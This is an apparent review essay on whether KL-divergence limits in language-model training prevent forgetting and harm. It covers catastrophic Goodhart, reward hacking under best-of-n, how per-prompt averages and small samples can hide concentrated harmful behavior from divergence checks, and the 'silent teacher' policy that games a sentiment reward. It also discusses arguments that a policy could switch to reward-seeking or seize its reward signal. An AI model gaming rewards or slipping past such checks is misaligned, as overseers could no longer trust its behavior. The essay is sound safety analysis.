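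KL(q ‖ reference) = KL(q ‖ C) − ln s

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals C. So the nearest perfect policy is the reference model with its mistakes filtered out, and its distance from the reference model is −ln s.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts, using brief working in 15%, long working in 9.9% and a formal proof in 0.1%. Filtering out its mistakes gives a policy that is ln 4 = 1.39 nats from the original and still mostly uses brief or long working. Supervised training on only formal proofs would give an equally accurate policy that is ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats from the original.

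Reinforcement learning repeats the filtering at each step, using samples from the current policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this leads to the one perfect policy with the smallest policy-first divergence. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet those conditions. Their forgetting law also uses the divergence in the other direction, but the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the small test, so the mismatch may not matter much.

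They also tested the explanation on the chemistry questions. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples and pushes the model away from wrong answers. They compared four methods that covered every combination of these two features. With both methods that used the model's own samples, the model stayed closer to the reference and forgot less, whether or not the method also pushed it away from wrong answers.

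*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) examines forgetting in supervised training. It represents the model as a mixture of old behavior, with weight w, and new behavior, with weight 1 − w. Training on new data alone minimizes KL(new ‖ mixture), which is zero only at w = 0, so keeping any of the old behavior raises the loss.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar mixture in *Retaining by Doing* and found a limit to the advantage of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually moved the new part of the mixture into place and left the old part alone. But it began to cause forgetting too when the new behavior was far from anything the policy already did, because there was no nearby solution for the policy's own samples to favor.

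In experiments on real models, Chen and colleagues tested a method they call Self-SFT, which sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest. By the algebra above, those samples come from the nearest perfect policy, but the trained models still forgot a great deal, and most moved far from the reference. Repeated training on a small, fixed set of samples can probably move a policy well past the distribution that produced them. When they generated fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

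### Tests on other models and tasks

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy across the other tasks, a math benchmark and two safety tests. They confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between forgetting and KL divergence. A linear relationship with KL divergence therefore explains about a quarter of the variation in forgetting (0.52² ≈ 0.27).

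The relation holds in some of their results for two small models but not in others. Each cell gives the reference-first KL divergence on the new task, then the drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 52.4; 6.9 | 39.3; 34.6 | 796.7; 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, answers from a larger model | 61.1; 26.2 | 48.4; 28.9 | 1,254.7; 24.2 |
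| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6; 1.6 | 4.1; 0.3 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0; 3.0 | 3.0; 14.0 | 896.1; 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, answers from a larger model | 47.8; 6.2 | 9.2; 11.9 | 846.6; 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5; 0.6 | 0.4; 0.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The divergences on Countdown are far larger than on the other tasks. They are probably summed over whole responses, so they grow with response length. Pooling the three tasks therefore mixes different scales and makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Within each task, the same figures give correlations of 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and Countdown, although each correlation is based on only six models.

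Those higher correlations come mostly from differences between training methods. For each model and task, GRPO had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. In six comparisons between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with higher divergence produced more forgetting only twice. In these data, divergence indicates little more than whether a model was trained with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which its developer already knows.

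Both teams used the reference-first version of the divergence, so its direction can't explain why this result is weaker than the one in *RL's Razor*. Noise may account for some of the difference, since Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples.

Noise is a bigger problem in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026). Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal wanted models to learn from new documents, such as news stories written after the original training, without losing other skills. For two models, they correlated the average divergence per token on the training documents with losses in instruction following and math. All four correlations were positive on synthetic news stories, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative on biomedical documents, between −0.40 and −0.55.

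Each correlation covers only six trained models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of the eight is close to that. The models also covered a narrow range. None was trained with reinforcement learning, and some of those trained on biomedical documents had hardly forgotten anything. For example, the Llama model had the same instruction-following score before and after ordinary fine-tuning on those documents. These results don't confirm the forgetting law in a realistic setting, but they are too weak to refute it.

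*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) challenges the claim that the training method doesn't matter. Evolution strategies make random changes to a model's weights and move toward the changes that score well. Performance on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, fell as divergence rose in models trained this way on Countdown, but stayed steady across a wider range of divergences in models trained with GRPO. The same amount of divergence can therefore come with forgetting under one method but not the other.

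*CRAFT* (2026) reports the most striking exception, a correlation of −0.65 between divergence on the new task and forgetting across 11 tasks. CRAFT trains a small add-on for each task and then merges related add-ons, giving less weight to those that have moved further. The correlation is negative because divergence is measured on the add-on before merging, while forgetting depends on how much weight the add-on gets in the merge.

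### New-task prompts and old-task prompts

Earlier researchers had linked forgetting to changes on old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues instead measured divergence on the new task for convenience, because a foundation model has too many old tasks to list. However, low divergence on one set of prompts does not guarantee low divergence on another.

Divergence on old tasks has a much firmer connection to forgetting. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that in one case the two are identical. Suppose a model has learned an old task so well that its predicted probabilities, p, match the true frequencies of the answers. Later training changes its predictions to q. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, was −Σ p ln p and is now −Σ p ln q. The increase is

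Σ p ln(p/q) = KL(p ‖ q)

which is the reference-first divergence on the old task.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, extend the connection to task scores. They prove that the average of a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(K/2), where K is the reference-first divergence per response on the old task's own prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change to 10 percentage points. From 2 nats upward, the bound no longer limits the change. They argue that divergence on the new task can stand in for K only when the two tasks are close enough.

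This could explain much of the disagreement. In the small image test, the two tasks shared a network and a set of outputs, so a change on one was likely to affect the other. A model that learns biomedical facts may change a lot on biomedical text without changing how it solves math problems. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the distance between tasks while holding everything else fixed.

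What Luo and colleagues did test was whether a KL penalty on the new task prevents forgetting. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, on five visual-reasoning tasks in turn, including navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may have seen older ones during pretraining, which would make those skills easier to keep. With GRPO, average accuracy in percent was:

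| Model | KL penalty | Right after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | No | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2 billion parameters | Yes | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| 4 billion parameters | No | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion parameters | Yes | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention, but their results are more favorable to it than that. Both models still forgot with the penalty, but their losses were about 40% smaller. The smaller model had learned much less with the penalty, so it had less to lose. The larger model learned nearly as much with the penalty as without it, and finished almost four points ahead. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of their comparisons, so its effect seems to vary across settings.

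Neither result directly tests the forgetting law. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their language-model runs, and their claim is about a model's final divergence, regardless of how training produced it.

Penalizing divergence on old tasks has worked better. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) has the model generate examples of its earlier tasks, which avoids storing old data. A tiny model that learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition one after another lost each skill as it learned the next, but kept them all when training included the generated examples. In a separate language-modeling test, a KL penalty on old data, real or generated, produced the least forgetting of the methods compared. Generated examples could also make old-task divergence easier to measure, although a model may not generate examples of every skill worth checking.

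### Damage inside the network

One result is a problem even for predictions based on divergence on old tasks. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained the same Qwen 3B model as Shenfeld and colleagues, also on science questions, and say they measured divergence on the benchmarks for old skills. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of those skills than the supervised one but moved further from the reference.

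They looked for an explanation in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. For each model, they searched for a circuit, a set of heads sufficient to produce its answers. The original model's circuit had 297 heads. After reinforcement learning, the model still used about 68% of them, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. In their view, a model can change its outputs considerably while keeping the internal components behind its old skills.

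The two findings can both be true, because a benchmark usually counts only whether the final answer is correct. If a model's probability for the right answer falls from 95% to 60%, the divergence rises but the score may not change. The evidence that circuits are a better predictor is still limited. Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied one model and found the circuits using chemistry questions, so the heads they counted may not be the ones that support the old skills. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so the reinforcement-learning model had more training in which to move away from the original. They give no figures for the divergences, so it is unclear how large the discrepancy was.

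Shenfeld and colleagues found mixed evidence on the same question. The similarity between the trained model's internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs and the original model's was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means no change. In the small image test, however, changes in internal activations predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

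### Reading a high or a low value

A high divergence on the new task is a good reason to test old skills, especially if other runs of the same model on the same task reached similar accuracy with less divergence. Alone, it is poor evidence of forgetting. In Chen's results, the Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO had a divergence of 70.6 nats and lost nothing, while the one trained on a larger model's instruction-following answers had a divergence of 61.1 and lost 26 points. Any divergence threshold low enough to flag the second model would also have wrongly flagged the first.

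Low divergence on the new task does not guarantee that a model has kept its old capabilities. Qwen lost 14 points after Self-SFT on general knowledge at a divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost 0.3 points after GRPO on the same task at a higher divergence of 4.1. A developer who skipped the old benchmarks because the divergence was low would have missed Qwen's loss.

Low divergence on old-task prompts is more informative, because it limits how far scores on similar prompts can fall. This limit is useful only when the divergence is very small, and the average can be low even when a rare skill or a few important tokens have changed a lot.

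If a developer can run only a few tests, results from Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest choosing ones for the capabilities that improved most in post-training, the stages after pretraining. Across seven benchmarks, the more a model had gained in post-training, the more it tended to lose when they fine-tuned it on new documents. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of their four models, and 0.56 for the fourth. Instruction following, math and coding declined most. Safety training is also part of post-training, and it too can wear off after harmless fine-tuning. When Qwen 2.5 7B learned the synthetic news stories, its math score fell by 25 points, but its score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, fell by less than 2. The divergence on the news stories is a single number, so it can't show which of the two scores fell more.

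## How much harm a small divergence allows

Divergence can rise without changing either the proxy reward or the gold reward, and Gao and colleagues warned that a tiny but well-chosen change could substantially alter a policy's behavior. They did not calculate how little divergence such a change needs, but the calculation is short.

### The minimum cost of a behavior

Take any behavior that a response either shows or doesn't, such as flattering the user or faking a test result. Suppose that, on a given prompt, the reference model shows it with probability q and the policy with probability p. The divergence between the two models is then the sum of three terms:

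- p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))
- p × the KL divergence among responses that show the behavior
- (1 − p) × the KL divergence among responses that don't

No KL divergence is negative, so dropping the last two terms leaves a lower bound:

KL(policy ‖ reference) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A policy reaches this minimum if it changes only how often the behavior occurs. It gives the same flattering responses as the reference, in the same proportions, and the same frank ones, but the balance between the two groups shifts. The minimum cost in nats is:

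| Probability under the reference | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Raised to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| One in a thousand | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 5% | | 0.02 | 0.83 | 3.0 |

If the reference model never shows a behavior, q is zero and showing the behavior at all requires infinite divergence, so any finite limit on divergence rules it out. Language models give almost every token some probability, so very little is strictly impossible. But a particular long response can be so improbable that no realistic limit would let it become common.

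A small divergence can make a behavior much more frequent if the reference model already shows it sometimes. A model that flatters users 5% of the time can come to flatter them half the time with a divergence of 0.83 nats. The 6-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues set for descriptive text would be enough to raise a one-in-a-million behavior to about 48%, and their 10-nat target for cheerful text would raise it to 76%.

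Rarity is weaker protection than it seems, because the divergence needed to make a behavior more common depends on the logarithm of q. If a behavior is a thousand times rarer under the reference, raising it to 1% takes only about 0.07 nats more. For a service that answers a million prompts a day, the 0.08 nats in the table could raise the number of such responses from one a day to 10,000. In the reference-first direction, raising a one-in-a-million behavior to 50% takes only 0.69 nats.

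These figures are minimums, and a real training run may diverge far more for the same change in behavior. Best-of-n sampling always does when the behavior is rare. Its output can show a behavior only if at least one of the n draws does, so it can make the behavior at most n times as likely. With n = 1,000, a one-in-a-million behavior reaches at most 0.1%, at a divergence of about 5.9 nats. A trained policy with the same divergence could show it almost half the time. A given divergence is therefore much more reassuring about rare behaviors under best-of-n than after training.

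### Averages over prompts and samples

The bound applies to each prompt separately, so the usual average over prompts can hide a harmful change. Suppose a policy always shows the one-in-a-million behavior on one prompt in a thousand and matches the reference on all the others. Its divergence is 13.8 nats on the affected prompts but averages only 0.014 nats over all prompts.

Concentrating the behavior this way causes a larger average divergence than spreading it out. A policy that shows the behavior 0.1% of the time on every prompt produces just as many harmful responses overall, with an average divergence of 0.006 nats. Both averages are tiny, but the concentrated policy is completely unreliable for anyone whose prompts are affected.

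A developer could look at the highest divergence on any single prompt instead of the average. That would reveal the 13.8 nats, but only if the test set included an affected prompt. A random set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including none, and a set of 100, the number of examples Chen and colleagues used for each estimate, has a 90% chance.

Sampling can miss even a change that affects every prompt. Suppose the policy has raised the behavior from one in a million to 1% everywhere, and a developer estimates the divergence by averaging the log-ratios of 100 responses. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 shows the behavior. In that case, every log-ratio is ln(0.99/0.999999), or about −0.01, so the estimate is slightly negative and looks like noise around zero. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token would help if the harmful responses differ from the ordinary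 ones early on, for instance at the first word, because the calculation would include the harmful continuation even though no sample followed it.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The harm a rare behavior does also depends on how extreme each instance is. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy reward that occasionally gives an enormous score by mistake. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and ask whether a limit on KL divergence keeps the error under control.

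The answer depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of a score above x shrinks as x grows. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution has a light tail, while a distribution whose probability of exceeding x is 1/x² has a heavy one. The derivation of the square-root ceiling on reward gains, σ√(2K), used the average of exp(t × reward) under the reference model. With a heavy tail, that average is infinite for every positive t, so the derivation gives no ceiling.

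Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. They treat "scores above t" as the behavior in the single-behavior bound. They raise the probability of such scores to c/t, for some constant c, and leave the relative probabilities unchanged among scores above t and among the rest. Each score above t adds to the mean in proportion to its probability, so together they add at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

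Suppose the probability that a score exceeds t is 1/t² under the reference model, and a policy raises it to 10/t. Scores above t average 2t in this distribution, so the mean rises by about 20 whatever the value of t. The table gives the divergence in nats for this distribution and for two light-tailed ones, where the same change raises the mean by about 10.

| Reward distribution | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
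|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, 1/t² | 0.60 | 0.011 | 0.00015 |
| Exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Standard normal | 500 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

Under the heavy tail, the policy achieves the same gain with less divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme responses. At t = 10,000, it gives an extreme response one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference.

The result carries over to language models, because each step only adds a token to the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when the divergence is close to zero, a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly. So if the gold reward has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its gold reward ends up no better than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after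 Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity. If the harm done by a model's worst responses has a heavy tail, some policies have an enormous average harm and almost no divergence from the reference model. If we take the quantity in the table to be harm, the first row gives the divergence needed to add 20 units of harm per response.

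### What training is likely to find

The theorem proves that such policies exist, which rules out any guarantee based on divergence alone, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case the gold reward may grow too.

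They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In their informal model, a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. Once the divergence is fixed, the policy can gain by making its hacks more extreme and lowering the quality of its responses to stay at the target. They expect the gold reward to end up near its starting level.

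They tested the heavy-tailed case in two experiments. The first simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 draws. The gold reward's standard deviation was twice the error's, except with one error distribution that has infinite variance. With normally distributed errors, the gold reward of the selected draw kept rising as n increased. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose at first and then started to fall at around n = 100 or n = 1,000, a divergence of 3.6 or 5.9 nats. With the infinite-variance errors, it never rose noticeably.

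In the second experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model using PPO and a controller with a target divergence of 0.5. The proxy reward was a reward model's score, which they treated as the gold reward, plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more than usual. Later, its responses were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

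Zhang, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with a less contrived reward in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). They raised the scores of an ordinary reward model to a high power, which kept the ranking of responses but stretched the extremes. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the policy rose and then collapsed, while the stretched reward generally kept climbing. The collapse did not occur when they replaced KL with divergences that penalize large probability ratios more heavily, a family closely related to the chi-squared divergence.

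Both teams deliberately made the reward tails heavy, so their experiments show what happens when rewards have heavy tails, but not whether real reward models have them. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the problem, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce other errors. For example, an agent trading stocks would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

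### Evidence from real reward models

The main reply to Kwa and colleagues' argument is their own result that KL regularization can work as intended. If the error and the gold reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the gold reward has no maximum, then the gold reward of the best policy rises without limit as the KL penalty is weakened.

They examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. No real reward model can strictly have a heavy tail, because a limited context length allows only finitely many responses, so there is a highest score. In practice, it matters whether the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large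 values.

Ordinary sampling is a poor way to check this. The extreme responses in the t = 10,000 example have a probability of one in 100 million under the reference, so 16,000 samples would almost certainly include none. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest score they found was only about 2.24, for a sequence with a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama.

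The paper calculates the divergence from the original model for a policy that gives this response 1% of the time and otherwise matches the original. The printed formula, 0.01 × (ln 0.01 − 1,339.70), has a sign error and would give −13.4. The response's log-probability is −1,339.70, so subtracting it adds 1,339.70 and gives the stated answer of 13.35 nats. The gain in reward also has a sign problem. The paper reports 0.026, but the subtraction as printed gives 0.019, and the larger figure is right only if the original model's average reward was −0.33 rather than 0.33.

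Either way, the exploit is a very inefficient use of divergence. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could instead draw all its responses from the top one in 630,000 of the original model's outputs, ranked by reward. The example is weaker evidence about exploits in general, because it considers only a single exact string. If many different strings exploit the reward model in the same way, the relevant q is their combined probability, which could be far higher.

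Later work mostly agrees that tails are light on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues describe widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a Skywork reward model's scores for a small Llama model's work on competition mathematics. In all nine cases of its broader check, the top 20% of scores fitted the tail of a normal distribution, although the rest of the distribution did not look normal.

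Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) seem to disagree in *Best-of-Tails* because they use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. They estimated tails for 500 prompts and found everything from light to heavy, but their scores lie between 0 and 1. Catastrophic Goodhart needs rare scores far above the rest, which that scale doesn't allow.

Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of model outputs. A pilot with 2,000 prompts suggested that adding noise to a model made the tail much heavier, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was about 30 times smaller. The scores also looked heavy-tailed, but the tails were light once Zhou corrected for the scores' upper limit of 1. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail model or check that their estimates were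 stable. Their reward scores, however, had no upper limit to distort the estimates.

The evidence is less reassuring for responses produced by optimization. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses under a KL penalty, the distribution of the policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As divergence grew, the target reward kept rising, while a separate reward model's rating rose and then fell. A reward model can therefore appear light-tailed on the reference model's outputs and still give extreme scores to a policy trained to exploit it.

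### Light tails with dependent errors

If reward models have light tails and light-tailed errors are harmless, it is unclear why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the gold reward.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a gold reward that follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for responses with a gold reward below −1 or above 1, but makes normally distributed errors, with a variance of 4, on the middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of gold reward. Yet very high proxy scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, because responses with a gold reward that high are much rarer. They state that the expected gold reward goes to 0 as the required proxy score rises, but it in fact approaches 1, because responses at the upper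 edge of the middling range need the smallest errors to reach that score. Their point still holds, because the expected gold reward would have risen without limit if the errors had been independent of the gold reward.

Real reward models seem to make errors of this kind. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each combination of problem and answering model. In 71% of cases, correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were more spread out.

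With a few samples, the higher average favors correct answers. With many, the highest score increasingly comes from the group with the wider spread. For normally distributed scores, the best of n draws is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

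Suppose correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers. The turning point then depends heavily on the standard deviation for wrong answers:

| Standard deviation, wrong answers | Turning point, n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 270,000 | 11.5 |
| 1.3 | about 260 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | about 7 | 1.1 |

A divergence budget that is safe for one problem can be far too large for another, even when the reward model is the same and the tails are light in both cases.

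An average over problems can hide this too. With one of the Skywork reward models, accuracy across all problems rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192, where the divergence is about 8 nats. On the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Some decline was inevitable because they chose those problems for the hacking, but a developer tracking only overall accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

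## When the reference model is itself an imperfect imitation

A harmful behavior uses up much of a divergence budget only if the reference model gives that behavior a low probability. But the reference model learned by imitating people's writing, so it only approximates the people whose judgment the developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a model while behaving very differently from the people the model imitates, and that more training data does little to fix this.

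### Close to the model, far from the people

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the reference model, and the reference model close to the people it imitates, while the policy is far from those people. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose that trusted people never take a certain action, and that the reference model takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. KL(people ‖ reference) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the model looks like an excellent imitation. A policy identical to the reference model is 0 nats from it. Yet KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that the people never take.

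The gap can be wide even when nothing is impossible. Suppose people show a behavior one time in a billion, the reference model one time in a thousand, and the policy half the time. Then:

| Divergence | Nats |
|---|---|
| KL(people ‖ reference) | 0.001 |
| KL(policy ‖ reference) | 2.8 |
| KL(policy ‖ people) | 9.7 |

The difference between 9.7 and 2.8 is the average of ln(reference/people) over the policy's own responses. Training the reference model constrains that ratio only on responses that people actually write, so overestimating a rare behavior barely raises the training loss. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy toward high-reward responses, which may be the ones where the reference model's estimates are worst.

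### A one-time cost for switching

The paper's main theorem is about an idealized imitator that considers every pattern of behavior a computer program could produce. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^-n, so shorter programs count for more. The imitator then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts what the trusted people do, and its own prediction is the weighted average. Theorists call this Solomonoff induction and use it as a model of very careful, open-minded learning, though no computer can run it exactly.

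For any program that predicts the people well, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and from then on chooses whatever actions earn the most reward. Data from before the event can't favor either program, since both predict it equally well. If the longer program needs 20 extra bits, its weight stays at 2⁻²⁰ of the shorter one's, or about a millionth. When the event happens, the imitator still gives a probability of roughly one in a million to a complete switch to reward-seeking, even if the people it imitates would never do that.

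A policy that makes the switch diverges from the imitator by at most ln(2²⁰) = 13.9 nats, which is about the smallest divergence that can make a one-in-a-million behavior certain. This bound includes everything the policy does afterwards, however long it runs, because the longer program predicts the later actions too. Before the event, the policy can match the imitator and add no divergence.

In general, for any target reward below the highest achievable, some policy exceeds the target with a divergence of less than ln 2 times the number of extra bits. That number is the bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and the target, plus a constant for the search procedure. (The paper divides by ln 2, but the proof supports multiplying by it, which roughly halves the bound.)

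Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work, not their theorem, for the claim that an agent that pushes an imperfect reward close to its maximum will tend to do damage, for instance by seizing control of the reward signal. They are interested in cases where such strategies are the only way to get near-maximal reward.

The bound is more worrying the smaller its constant is. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small, since it covers only the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. It is small compared with a lifetime of actions, but 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, or 555 nats, far more than the budgets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a policy could start maximizing reward within an ordinary budget. Simpler changes in behavior could require much less divergence, however, and a model trained on human writing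 may in effect have short descriptions for some elaborate behaviors.

### Why more data helps so slowly

Data can count against a switching program only after its event has happened and the people have carried on as before. More data therefore helps because more of the simple events have already happened, and the simplest event that hasn't takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data.

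The proof relies on future time steps that have very short descriptions. "Step number 10¹⁰⁰" is one example, and there is always a later step with a short description. As a more familiar example, the paper compares the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest first-time event from your second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because the cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

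The result covers events at any future time, but a step number with a very short description may come long after any real agent has stopped running. For an agent that runs for a year, the safe budget could therefore grow faster than the theorem suggests. The argument is stronger for an agent in a changing world, where simple new events keep occurring for reasons unrelated to the step number.

### The silent teacher

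To see whether anything similar happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which had been near the state of the art, served as the reference model and also wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier scored each of those replies from 0 to 1, and the score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

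They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a good setting. A weak penalty stopped constraining the policy once it found a strategy with high enough reward, and a strong one kept it from learning much. They instead built the limit into the network, which mixed the trained distribution with Mixtral's to keep total divergence over the conversation within a budget. They raised the budget gradually during training, to 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others.

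With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and silent turns use few tokens, so more of them fit into a conversation. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. It used much of its budget on the first few turns, after which staying silent added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or reliably get empty replies from the student, but it used almost all its budget trying.

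Each additional empty turn adds less divergence because a language model tends to continue whatever pattern it sees. Suppose the reference model gives an empty first turn a probability of 1%, an empty second turn 20%, a third 60%, and every later one 99%. A policy that always leaves all twenty turns empty then diverges from the reference model by 6.9 nats. If the probability had stayed at 1%, the divergence would have been 92 nats.

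Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. Each cell shows the percentage of comparisons won by the first teacher named, then the percentage won by the other. The margins of error are 2 to 5 points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy, reference model | 11.3, 88.7 | 4.0, 96.0 |
| 10-nat policy, reference model | 15.3, 84.7 | 29.0, 71.0 |
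| 20-nat policy, 10-nat policy | 17.7, 82.3 | 14.3, 85.7 |

In this experiment, higher divergence went with a worse teacher, as the gauge view predicts. But the lower budget offered little protection, since the 10-nat policy lost to the reference model almost as often as the 20-nat policy did.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the policy had moved further from real people than from Mixtral. If a policy always shows a behavior and its divergence from the reference is 10 nats, the behavior must have a probability of at least one in 22,026 under the reference. They doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you," but this is a guess, since they didn't count such conversations. The calculation also assumes a policy that is always silent. The 10-nat policies were silent only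 part of the time, which requires less divergence.

The experiment tests only part of the theory. It shows that reinforcement learning can find a simple behavior, unlike a human's, that an imitative model hasn't ruled out, and can make it persist with little divergence from that model. It does not show that policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general. Silence probably did earn close to the maximum here, but, as Cohen and colleagues note, that isn't what made it simple. They also didn't compare familiar situations with new ones, so they didn't test the role of unprecedented events. The evidence comes from one base model, one opening transcript, one crude reward and six usable runs. They acknowledge that current models and training are too weak to show the full failure, and that real systems are not Solomonoff inductors. They reply that if a perfectly careful reasoner has this problem,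 increasingly careful learning systems might develop it too.

### Total divergence and divergence per token

The team then retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Despite the lower average, the teacher's turns were empty about as often as before with 10 nats. With 20 nats, they were empty more often, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence.

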